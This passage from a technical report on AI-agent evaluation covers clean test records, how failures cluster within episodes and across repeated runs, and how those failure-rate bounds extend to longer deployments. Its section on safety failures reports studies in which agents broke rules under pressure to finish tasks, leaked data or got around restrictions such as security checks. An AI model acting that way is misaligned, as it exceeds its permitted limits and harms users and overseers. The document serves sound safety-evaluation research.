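Salako and Muhammad accept that worst-case priors do not describe what the assessor thinks. The assessor holds only the few stated beliefs, and the worst-case prior shows which unfavourable conclusions those beliefs fail to exclude. In some cases the method gives zero confidence that a system will handle its next demands, even after many successes. Salako and Muhammad think dismissing this as too cautious would be a mistake, because it shows that the stated evidence is too weak to rule out a very bad system. Someone who finds the answer absurd presumably knows something more about the system, and can add that as a stated belief and defend it. As the stated beliefs become more detailed, the result approaches that of an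 ordinary Bayesian calculation with a full prior.

This is a good reply when the question is whether to accept or reject a system, which is the decision Salako and Muhammad have in mind. It is weaker when a developer has to choose between two agents. Winkler and colleagues warn that trying to be conservative may backfire. For example, suppose an old agent is known from long use to fail in 1% of episodes, and a new one has passed 200 episodes without a failure. The new agent's upper bound is 1.49%, so a developer who compares worst cases will keep the old agent. But under a uniform prior, there is an 87% probability that the new agent fails less often.

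## How strongly failures cluster within agent episodes

The bound on the per-step failure rate p depends on c, the mean number of failed steps in a failing episode. Experiments on agents that fail give some idea of how large c is. Steps in one episode may fail together because one error makes later errors more likely, because the whole task is hard, or because the agent begins with a misreading or a disposition that affects everything it does.

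When errors cause later errors, the resulting clustering doesn't affect the chance of a clean record, because it starts only after a first error. Suppose an agent has a hazard of 0.03% per step until its first error, then fails at 10% of the remaining steps. Its per-episode failure probability is 1.49%, the same as if every step failed independently at 0.03%. But its failing episodes average about 3.5 failed steps, so p is 0.10% instead of 0.03%. Hard tasks and early misreadings act before the first error, so they also affect the hazard.

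### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether language models make more mistakes after seeing their own. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The main tests covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best completed fifteen turns without an error less than half the time.

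A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on, either because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes.

To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, but larger models lost less, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that it comes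 from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors will probably contain another.

By contrast, the Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, which write out their thinking before they answer, were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter what share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing older turns from the context also helped a model without reasoning, but telling models to check their earlier work did not reliably solve the problem.

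Reasoning does not protect models in every setting. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight kinds of task and found that failed attempts in the context made new answers worse. The effect was largest in small open models, but it also appeared in frontier models. Labelling the failed attempt as incorrect generally didn't stop the model from repeating errors with a similar structure. A model adding up numbers can ignore all its earlier answers except the last total, but a model retrying a problem has a whole line of failed reasoning it can copy. An agent retrying a failed command also has a failed attempt it can copy. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models repeat a call they have just seen fail, even when the feedback is perfect.

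An agent's mistakes can also change its environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that researchers established self-conditioning using artificial histories and no environment. If an agent has deleted a file, removing the deletion from its history does not restore the file, and it makes the agent less likely to notice what went wrong.

### One model, two very different values of c

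How long an error lasts depends heavily on its type. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning on 400 simple records, one after another. For each record, the model had to write a line number, copy a code, add two numbers and say whether the code had appeared before. Its earlier answers stayed in the context.

In 20 episodes the model never got a line number wrong. When Serval then inserted irrelevant text before every record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 episodes. The model rarely recovered, and 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had a wrong number. That is an average of about 254 of the 400 steps in each episode, so c was about 254.

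The model's errors in spotting repeated codes were much more scattered. On one of Serval's two machines, it made 79 such errors, spread over 19 of the 20 episodes without added text, so c was 4.2. The same number of errors scattered at random would have given a c of about 4.0. Because almost every episode contained an error of this kind, the comparison can't rule out moderate clustering, but it rules out a pattern in which every episode is either entirely good or entirely bad.

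The value of 254 also depends on Serval's scoring rule, which counted a line number as correct only if it matched the record's true position. Under the rule that Sinha and colleagues used, a count that is ten too high but rises by one each time would be wrong only once. To test how such an error persists, Serval raised one line number by ten partway through 20 episodes. The model continued from the wrong number in all of them. When a reminder of the correct number preceded every later record, the model returned to the right count within two steps. A single reminder after the first natural error was less effective, and only four of the 15 episodes that received one then stayed correct to the end.

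Agents on more realistic tasks also repeat mistakes. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and estimated that something like self-conditioning was involved in 20% of those on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). The estimates are rough because the researchers had to judge from descriptions of each failure whether earlier mistakes had caused later ones.

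Agents recover from some errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that after an agent had done this once, it also recovered from 56.8% of later errors. It recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. The agent may have learned from its first recovery, or some types of error may be easier to recover from. In either case, quick recoveries lower c.

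### Hard tasks and a falling hazard

Some tasks are harder than others at every step. If each step of a fifty-step task has an independent 1% chance of failing, failing episodes average 1.3 failed steps. At 5% the average is 2.7, and at 20% it is 10. Difficulty alone therefore produces a large c only if some tasks are very hard for the agent.

Much of the debate about hazards in agents uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR times people on each task, then runs agents on it repeatedly. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for results on 170 of these tasks, mostly in software and research engineering: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task length increases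 by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 32% (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate and used a more flexible Weibull curve. The curve's shape parameter, k, equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard falls. Ord found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, a tenfold increase in task length cuts the hazard by about 60%. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

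But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can give the same curve even if each task's hazard is constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 1% per minute and half have a hazard of 10%. At the start, the average hazard is 5.5%. After ten minutes, the agent has not yet failed in 90% of the easy tasks but only 35% of the hard ones, so the average over the surviving runs is 3.5%. After thirty minutes it is 1.5%, because nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks. The beta-binomial model's hazard falls for the same reason.

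Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves fitted to METR's data can't exclude it. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard but some tasks were harder than others, and the fitted k was 0.53.

### What repeated runs reveal

Zhao showed that running an agent twice on each task can help separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard λ and takes t minutes, one run succeeds with probability e^(−λt). Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task of length 2t. Because this holds for every λ, the chance of two successes at one length should equal the chance of one success at double that length, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at all lengths. The matching length is more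 than double if the hazard falls during a task, and less than double if it rises.

In METR's newer data, the equivalent task was typically about 1.6 times as long, which points to a rising hazard. Neither of METR's two data releases contains reliable evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For all five of the strongest models in the older release, the 95% interval for the multiple lay entirely below two. The newer data are less clear, because the interval lay below two for only three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way, and for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

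These results also depend on the assumption that a long task is like a short one, only longer. If long tasks are harder for agents per minute, the hazard could appear to rise even though it is constant within each task. METR's data can't show whether this happens, because no task appears at several lengths.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of this difficulty by using tasks that repeat one operation, such as replacing letters in a string according to a fixed rule. As the output grew longer, the chance that all of it was correct fell faster than it would with a constant error rate. Visible earlier errors can't explain this, because an output with any errors doesn't count as correct. The models seem to become less reliable on long outputs even before their first mistake.

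However, a rising hazard does not by itself make failures cluster. If it rises the same way in every episode, failures will come late but need not be concentrated in a few episodes. In the second half of an episode, Serval's model was about nine times as likely as in the first half to misjudge whether a code had appeared before, but those errors were spread over nearly all the episodes.

### Measured correlations between runs

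A published value of ρ may not measure the correlation used in the design effect. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks and calculated an intraclass correlation. On GAIA, it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o at the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 at the easiest. On FRAMES, where agents must find and combine information from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight setups.

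These correlations are between runs of the same task, so they measure how consistently an agent passes or fails it. The ρ in the design effect is instead the correlation between steps in the same episode. An agent that always fails the same tenth of tasks and passes the rest has a correlation of 1 between runs, whether its c is 1 or 50. Putting the published correlations into the design effect for fifty-step episodes would give factors of 16 to 39, but these would not measure how failures cluster within an episode.

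In these results, many failures depend on the task, but how strongly they do differs between models. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5 had a much higher correlation than GPT-4o (0.63 against 0.30). On FRAMES, where both models had web search, GPT-5's correlation was lower (0.50 against 0.74). GPT-5 was more accurate on both benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that a better model's failures will be more concentrated in particular tasks, or less.

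Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found similar consistency in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. If runs were independent and success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a person, a model's repeated runs on a task should have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of cases. The actual share was 83%. Part of the difference is presumably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and such variation can make a constant hazard appear to fall.

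### Mistakes made early

A mistake that the agent never corrects affects every step after it. If it is equally likely to begin at any of fifty steps, failing episodes average 25.5 failed steps, and the bound on p from 200 clean episodes is 0.76%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a set of 1,794 annotated runs by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. A judge who marks only the symptoms will therefore get a much lower c than one who marks every step from the first error onwards.

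*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that the first errors in failed runs were most common at the beginning and the end. In a fifty-step episode, an uncorrected error at step 5 leaves 46 failed steps, while one at step 45 leaves six. Uncorrected failures in these agents would therefore tend to be either very long or very short. Errors also occurred in 36.9% of successful runs. A judge that checks only the final result would count those episodes as clean, so its record can't support a bound on the rate of failed steps.

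Larger models may be more prone to failures that depend on the start of an episode. In 11 of 20 episodes in Serval's experiment, Qwen3-32B either made an error within 25 steps or made none in 400. Qwen3-8B did so in only two. The Qwen3-32B result is consistent with a model that either settles into the task correctly at the start or does not. But the sample is small, and the difference between the models is not statistically significant under the strictest correction for the number of comparisons Serval made.

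### From ordinary mistakes to safety failures

Most of these experiments concern mistakes such as a wrong sum or a lost count, but developers are often more worried about an agent that leaks data or gets around a restriction. Self-conditioning could make these failures cluster too, because an agent with one broken rule in its history may be more likely to break another. An agent that has taken a password it should not use may also use it at every later step. But an agent that breaks a rule to get past an obstacle may do so once and finish the task normally.

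*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) directly measured how long safety failures last by checking every control step in 22,500 episodes in which AI models controlled simulated robots. Excessive force usually lasted one to four steps, and the median episode with this violation spent less than 2% of its steps above the limit. When a robot pushed a nearby object out of place, the object stayed there, and the violation covered a median of 20% to 31% of the episode. The next table shows what these shares would mean for the running example if they also held in fifty-step episodes.

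| Kind of failure | Share of steps failed in a failing episode | c in fifty steps | 95% bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive force | under 2% | about 1 | 0.03% |
| Object out of place | 20–31% | 10–16 | 0.30–0.46% |
| Wrong line numbers in Serval's test | 63% | 32 | 0.94% |
| Misreading from the first step | 100% | 50 | 1.49% |

The robot figures are medians, and a few very long violations could make the mean higher. A robot's control step is also much shorter than a typical action by a software agent. But the contrast between a brief push and a displaced object probably applies to software too. A violation such as sending one private message ends with that action, while switching off a security check leaves the system exposed until someone switches it back on.

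Some safety failures have a cause that is present from the start. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gave agents tasks that they could not complete within the rules. Changing only the prompt, so that it pressed the agent to finish, raised the share of runs with a violation from 38.9% to 68.8% among open-weight models and from zero to 27.1% for a commercial model. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) combined instructions to complete the task with further prompts whenever the agent stopped. In 439 cases the agent broke a rule only under this pressure, and in half of those it did so before any further prompt arrived, so the initial instructions were enough.

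If every episode contains the same instructions, they raise the failure rate in all episodes and need not cause clustering. If only some users write such instructions, violations will cluster in those users' episodes, much as ordinary mistakes cluster in hard tasks.

How strongly failures cluster may depend more on the type of task than on the model. *SafetyDrift* (2026) found points of no return on the way to a safety violation in some kinds of task but not in others. Agents were more prone to drift towards violations in tasks involving communication or data handling than in technical ones. A preliminary comparison suggested that these patterns came from the structure of the task rather than the model. If so, a developer has a better case for estimating c from an earlier model's failures on the same tasks.

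Safety studies rarely need c, so they may not report it. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, calls a run unsafe if at least one of the agent's executed actions broke a safety criterion. This gives an estimate of q but not of c. Researchers who have already judged each action could report the number of violations per unsafe run without new tests.

Even those counts would come from agents that fail often, and the rarer failures of an agent with a clean record may cluster differently. In the persistence experiments, more than a third of the open-weight models' runs contained a violation even without the added pressure, and GPT-4o failed 93% of its attempts at GAIA's hardest questions. A c close to 1 is reasonable for a failure that is confined to one action and has no lasting effect. For a failure that changes the agent's surroundings or its understanding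 of the task, the evidence supports a c of at least ten in a fifty-step episode and does not exclude fifty.

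## Whether test episodes are independent of one another

The bound of 1.49% on q assumes that the 200 episodes are independent trials. Suppose the tester wrote 20 tasks and ran each one ten times, and the agent always fails at one kind of task, which makes up 5% of what users ask for, but never fails at the rest. A random draw of 20 tasks misses that kind 36% of the time. When that happens, all 200 episodes are clean, and a thousand more runs of the same tasks would be clean too. With 200 different tasks drawn at random, the chance of missing it would be about one in 28,500.

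*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' test reports with results at or near zero. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with thirty attempts at each. Neither count can simply be treated as the number of independent trials. If an agent completes 200 runs of one task without a failure, the upper bound on q is 1.49% for that task but 95% for tasks in general, because the tester sampled only one task.

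### Fixed causes and varying causes

Using the same model in all 200 episodes doesn't make them dependent. Flips of a bent coin share the bend and are still independent, because the bend only sets the probability of heads. In the same way, the model helps to set q, and chance in its choice of words makes one run differ from another. The shared model is a problem only if the developer wants to draw a conclusion about other models, such as the next one trained by the same method, because for that purpose all 200 episodes count as a single trial.

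The same reasoning applies to prompts and simulated environments. A system prompt that will never change is part of the agent, but if each customer will write a different one, a test with one prompt has sampled one case out of many. Similarly, suppose the 20 tasks all take place on four simulated websites, while users will send the agent to thousands of real ones. In the worst case, where the website alone determines whether the agent fails, the test amounts to four independent trials and the bound on q is 53%.

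Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured a similar limit on 22 benchmarks. They separated the effect of the model from that of its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, rankings of complete agents had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. With so few scaffolds tested, even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. A clean record has the same weakness, although it concerns failure rates rather than rankings. If users will run the model in several scaffolds, extra tasks can't make up for testing it in only one.

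Episodes usually share a judge as well, and running more of them can't reveal failures that the judge can't detect. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that automated graders can also have systematic biases, such as favoring longer answers or models from their own family.

Tasks are the main concern because they always vary in use. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish an agent's success rate on a fixed set of tasks from its rate on the wider population of tasks. More runs on the fixed set can make the uncertainty about the first rate as small as the tester likes, but can't remove the uncertainty about tasks outside the set. NIST, the American standards agency, calls the two rates "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

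The clean record therefore supports two bounds on q. For the 20 tasks tested, the 200 runs are independent because only chance within each run varies, so the agent's average failure probability on those tasks is at most 1.49%. For the whole pool from which the tester drew the tasks, the safe bound is 13.9%, because it counts only 20 trials, one per task.

### How often a failing task fails again

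The bound for the pool is lower than 13.9% if failures on a task are partly random. Call a task failing if at least one of its R runs fails. Let u be the probability that a task is failing, and f the mean number of failed runs on a failing task. By the same argument that gave p = qc/L,

q = uf / R.

Twenty clean tasks put an upper bound of 13.9% on u. With R = 10, the upper bound on q is 1.39% × f, where f is between 1 and 10. We can't estimate f from a clean test, for the same reason we can't estimate c from one.

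Agents that do fail give some idea of how strongly episodes are correlated. Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 between runs of the same GAIA question. These figures are relevant here because they compare whole runs, though they can't be used as the correlation between steps. Different tasks can also be related. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.037 between tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories.

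The beta-binomial model can turn these correlations into bounds on the failure rate if the failure probability is drawn once per task instead of once per episode. The next table gives these bounds for 20 groups of ten clean episodes.

| Correlation between episodes in a group | Where it was measured | Failed runs per failing group (f) | 95% bound on q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (independent episodes) | 1.07 | 1.49% |
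| 0.037 | Tasks from one repository | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 0.30 | GPT-4o, hardest GAIA questions | 2.5 | 3.4% |
| 0.77 | GPT-5, easiest GAIA questions | 6.0 | 8.4% |
| 1 | (the task decides everything) | 10 | 13.9% |

Ten tasks from one repository therefore provide nearly as much information as ten unrelated ones, but ten runs of one GAIA question may provide less than two unrelated questions would. As with c, though, these estimates come from agents that failed often. Task difficulty may also not explain all of the variation. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that a model of agent ability and task difficulty fitted repeated evaluations much better once they allowed for extra variation.

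### The nested design effect

The discount for correlated steps also has to allow for repeated tasks. Let ρ₁ be the average correlation between two steps of the same episode, and ρ₂ the average correlation between two steps from different episodes on the same task. A task contributes RL steps, each with variance p(1 − p). Each step has L − 1 companions in its own episode and (R − 1)L in the other runs of its task. Adding up the variances and covariances, the number of failed steps on a task has variance

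RLp(1 − p) × [1 + (L − 1)ρ₁ + (R − 1)Lρ₂].

The factor in square brackets is the nested design effect. With one run per task, it reduces to the simple design effect.

In the running example, let ρ₁ be 0.1 and ρ₂ be 0.05. The design effect is then

1 + 49 × 0.1 + 450 × 0.05 = 28.4,

and the 10,000 steps are worth about 352 independent ones. The discounted bound on p is 0.85%, compared with 0.18% for 200 unrelated tasks. Although ρ₂ is only half of ρ₁, it accounts for most of the discount, because each step has so many more companions in other runs than in its own. If both correlations were 1, the design effect would be 500, leaving 20 effective steps and a bound of 13.9%.

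Like the simple discount, this one usually overstates the bound for a clean record, but it can also slightly understate it. If every failing task had the same number of failed steps, these two correlations would give a bound of 0.91%.

Repeating the same 20 tasks soon adds little, because the effective sample can't exceed 20/ρ₂, or 400 steps. Going from ten runs per task to twenty raises the effective sample from 352 steps to 375, while going from 20 tasks to 40, with ten runs each, raises it to 704.

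### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this kind of correction to the evaluation of language models. Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommended a tool from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. A standard error measures how far an estimated score typically lies from the true one. Its clustered version is

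√[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)],

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of questions, s̄ the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If the scores in a group tend to be high together or low together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

In results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP, two reading comprehension tests. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The design effect is the square of this factor, about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions carried as much information as about 700 independent ones. Miller also warned against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. Mustahsan and colleagues treat them as independent in one formula, which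 divides by the total number of runs, although their later analysis separates tasks from runs.

Clustering corrections can fail when a test has few groups. Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of each problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random from the test data and recalculates the score, raised this to 85%. But for 40 programming tasks from a single repository, the bootstrap's intervals contained the true score 0% of the time, because a test with one repository has no information about differences between repositories.

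Qiu got much better results by estimating the correlation from other data, either separate questions or earlier agents' results, and widening the ordinary intervals to match. The widened intervals had 93–98% coverage. For programming tasks, the public results of three earlier agents were nearly as useful for planning as those of ten.

### What works when nothing has failed

Like the survey methods, these corrections fail on a clean record. All the products in Miller's formula are zero, and Qiu's method widens an interval whose width is zero. *ClawsBench* (2026), a safety test for office agents, uses a cluster bootstrap that treats each task as the independent unit. That is the right unit, but resampling 20 tasks with no failures can only produce samples with no failures.

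Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise the normal approximation behind the ordinary interval. In their simulations with 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. For independent questions, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that still has a sensible width when no failures are observed. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in general. It is safer for a clean record, though, because the Wilson limit can be too low. For 200 clean episodes, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 1.33%, but an agent with that failure rate would produce a clean record 6.8% of the time, not 5%.

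For clustered questions, they use a Bayesian beta-binomial model with one prior for the average score and another for how much groups differ. It was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every sample size. It also gives a result for a clean record, as the next table shows for the 20 tasks with ten runs each.

| Method | 95% upper limit on q |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 |
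| Clustered standard error | 0 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0 |
| Exact formula, 200 episodes as trials | 1.49% |
| Clustered model of Bowyer and colleagues | about 8% |
| Exact formula, 20 tasks as trials | 13.9% |

The 8% figure depends heavily on the prior for how much risk varies between tasks. If we assume that all tasks are equally risky, the same model gives about 1.5%.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, extends the Bayesian approach to several levels, such as runs within tasks and tasks within subjects. Its models estimate all the levels at once and pull each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where data are scarce. In one example, an AI model got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Pooling the questions would give an average of 78%, because most concern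 reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the scores for the two subjects. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark. Their estimates of how much reasoning helps were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from the cluster bootstrap.

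A hierarchical model can run on a clean record, but its default settings may be badly wrong for one. The prior in that example suits benchmark scores, which are usually far from 0 and 100%. It gives a failure rate below 1.5% a probability of less than one in a thousand, so it would raise the estimated failure rate of a very safe agent. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it, which is essential when failures are rare.

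To use any of these methods, a tester must also know which tasks belong together. A tester who writes 200 tasks from 20 templates may in effect have 20 groups, even if the tasks aren't labeled by template. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts automatically by the similarity of their text. This made performance estimates more accurate on benchmarks of resistance to attack. But tasks that look different can still share a cause, such as a broken tool that both require.

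### Spending a fixed number of steps

A tester with 10,000 steps can use them for more tasks, more runs of each task or longer episodes. The table compares five plans, all with ρ₁ = 0.1 and ρ₂ = 0.05. The last column assumes that the task alone determines the outcome.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Steps per episode | Effective steps | Discounted bound on p | Worst-case bound on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
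| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 5,263 | 0.06% | 0.30% |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 1,695 | 0.18% | 1.49% |
| 100 | 2 | 50 | 1,190 | 0.25% | 2.95% |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 352 | 0.85% | 13.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 500 | 196 | 1.5% | 13.9% |

Comparing the first and last rows takes some care, because q refers to episodes of ten steps in one and 500 in the other. The last row is also somewhat pessimistic, since the average correlation between steps may fall as episodes get longer. For episodes of a given length, new tasks are always at least as good as repeats for bounding q. If qₜ is the failure probability on task t, the chance of R clean runs on one randomly drawn task is the average of (1 − qₜ)^R over the pool. This is never less than (1 − q)^R, the chance of R clean runs on different tasks. An agent with a given q is therefore at least as likely to pass a test made of repeats, so passing that test is at best equally strong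 evidence of a low q.

Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same advice for estimating accuracy. With T tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

σ_b²/T + σ_w²/(TR),

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of one task. If TR is fixed, only the first term can change, and it shrinks as T grows. When σ_b² is five times σ_w², 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with forty runs each.

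The calculation changes if writing a task is expensive. Suppose a new task costs as much as A runs. The total cost is then proportional to T(A + R), and the variance for a given cost is smallest when

R = √(A × σ_w²/σ_b²).

If A is 20, the formula gives about seven runs per task when the correlation between runs of one task is 0.30, and two or three when it is 0.77. The formula minimises the variance of an estimate, so it is only a rough guide for a test that the developer expects to be clean.

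Another way to save steps is to start episodes partway through a long task. Developers do this when they test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. In these tests, a clean record means the agent never succeeded at any stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the most efficient plan eventually divides the attempts equally among the stages the agent would rarely get through. It also shows how a hidden shared cause can make such a test misleading. Suppose a task has two stages, and in 1% of attempts at the whole task something makes both stages easy, while in the other 99% both are impossible. Tests of each stage from a fresh start would find a success rate of 1%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 0.01% for the whole task, but the agent completes it 1% of the time.

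### The case for repeats

The argument for new tasks depends on all tasks mattering equally and the pool being large. If an agent moves a company's customer database once a month, the developer wants to know how often that task goes wrong. If the agent deletes the wrong table in 1% of runs, purely by chance, one test run has a 1% chance of revealing it and 300 runs have a 95% chance. Testing the agent on other kinds of tasks might never reveal it.

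Such assurance takes many episodes if many tasks need it. *CORE-RL* calculates that about 45 clean episodes are enough for a bound of 5% at 90% confidence. Setting a separate bound for each of twenty critical tasks would therefore take about 900 episodes. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) scores every test scenario by the harm a failure would cause, so that a tester with few trials can use them where failures matter most.

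Sometimes the test covers most of the tasks the agent will do. If a bank will use an agent for exactly 20 procedures, equally often, and the tester runs each ten times, the bound of 1.49% applies. If there are 25 procedures, the tester picks 20 at random, and the agent either always or never fails on each procedure, the test may have missed one on which it always fails. If there were two such procedures, the chance of missing both would be only 3.3%, so the 95% bound on q is 1 in 25, or 4%, instead of 13.9%.

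Repeats also help in comparing two agents. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that work on computer networks, replays the same faults under every test condition. A hard fault is hard in every condition, so its effect largely cancels out, and the comparison depends on the cases where one condition led to damage and another did not. But if neither agent fails, there are no such cases to compare.

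Repeating tasks is the only direct way to estimate f. The developer can run each task ten times with an earlier version of the agent that does fail. If the tasks that version fails average three failed runs out of ten, and the new agent's failures recur equally often, the clean record on 20 tasks supports a bound on q of about 4.2%.

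## Applying the bound to longer episodes and to deployment

Developers often test an agent on shorter tasks than its users will set, because long episodes cost more to run and judge. The 200 clean episodes in the running example have 50 steps each. If users give the agent 500-step tasks that begin in the same way as the test tasks, the upper bound on the chance of a failure in the first 50 steps is still 1.49%. But the test contains no evidence about the other 450 steps, so a bound for the whole episode depends on what the developer assumes about the hazard after step 50.

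If the hazard is the same at every step, a 500-step episode is like ten short ones in a row. It is clean with a probability of at least

0.05^(10/200) = 0.05^(1/20) = 86.1%,

so the bound on q for long episodes is 13.9%. If the only possible fault is there from the start and shows within 50 steps, as when an agent misreads its instructions, an episode that is clean at step 50 will stay clean, and the bound remains 1.49%. If the hazard begins after step 50, there is no bound at all. For example, an agent may replace its history with a summary at step 200, when the full text no longer fits into the model's input. If the summary always omits a crucial instruction, the agent could pass every 50-step test and fail in every 500-step episode.

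The Weibull curve that Ord fitted to AI agents covers many cases in between. Under that curve, the total hazard over 500 steps is 10^k times the total over 50 steps, where a k above 1 means the hazard rises as the episode goes on.

| How the hazard changes | 95% bound on q for 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Fault present from the start, visible within 50 steps | 1.49% |
| Beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1 | 3.1% |
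| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 5.8% |
| Constant | 13.9% |
| Weibull, k = 1.5 | 37.7% |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 77.6% |
| Begins after step 50 | none |

Correlation can therefore make the bound for long episodes lower or higher than it would be under independence. When tasks vary in difficulty, as in the beta-binomial model, the hazard falls and the bound is below 13.9%. The bound is at most 13.9% whenever the hazard does not rise, because no later stretch of 50 steps is then riskier than the first.

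Correlation makes the figure for longer episodes worse when errors in early steps cause failures later. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 0.1% chance of writing a wrong fact into its notes, which the judge does not count as a failure. After 200 steps the agent reads its notes, and any wrong fact in them makes every remaining step fail. A 50-step test of this agent is always clean, but 18.1% of its 500-step episodes fail.

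Ord's fit to METR's data gave a k of about 0.6, which means a falling hazard and a bound of 5.8%. But Zhao's analysis of repeated runs found some signs of a rising hazard within individual tasks, so a developer can't safely assume that the hazard falls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for long periods that behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, which would make the hazard rise, and it recommends that tests match the length of episodes in real use. A developer who tests at full length doesn't need to assume anything about the hazard, but with the same 10,000 steps the bound is still 13.9%.

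### How many failures to expect in use

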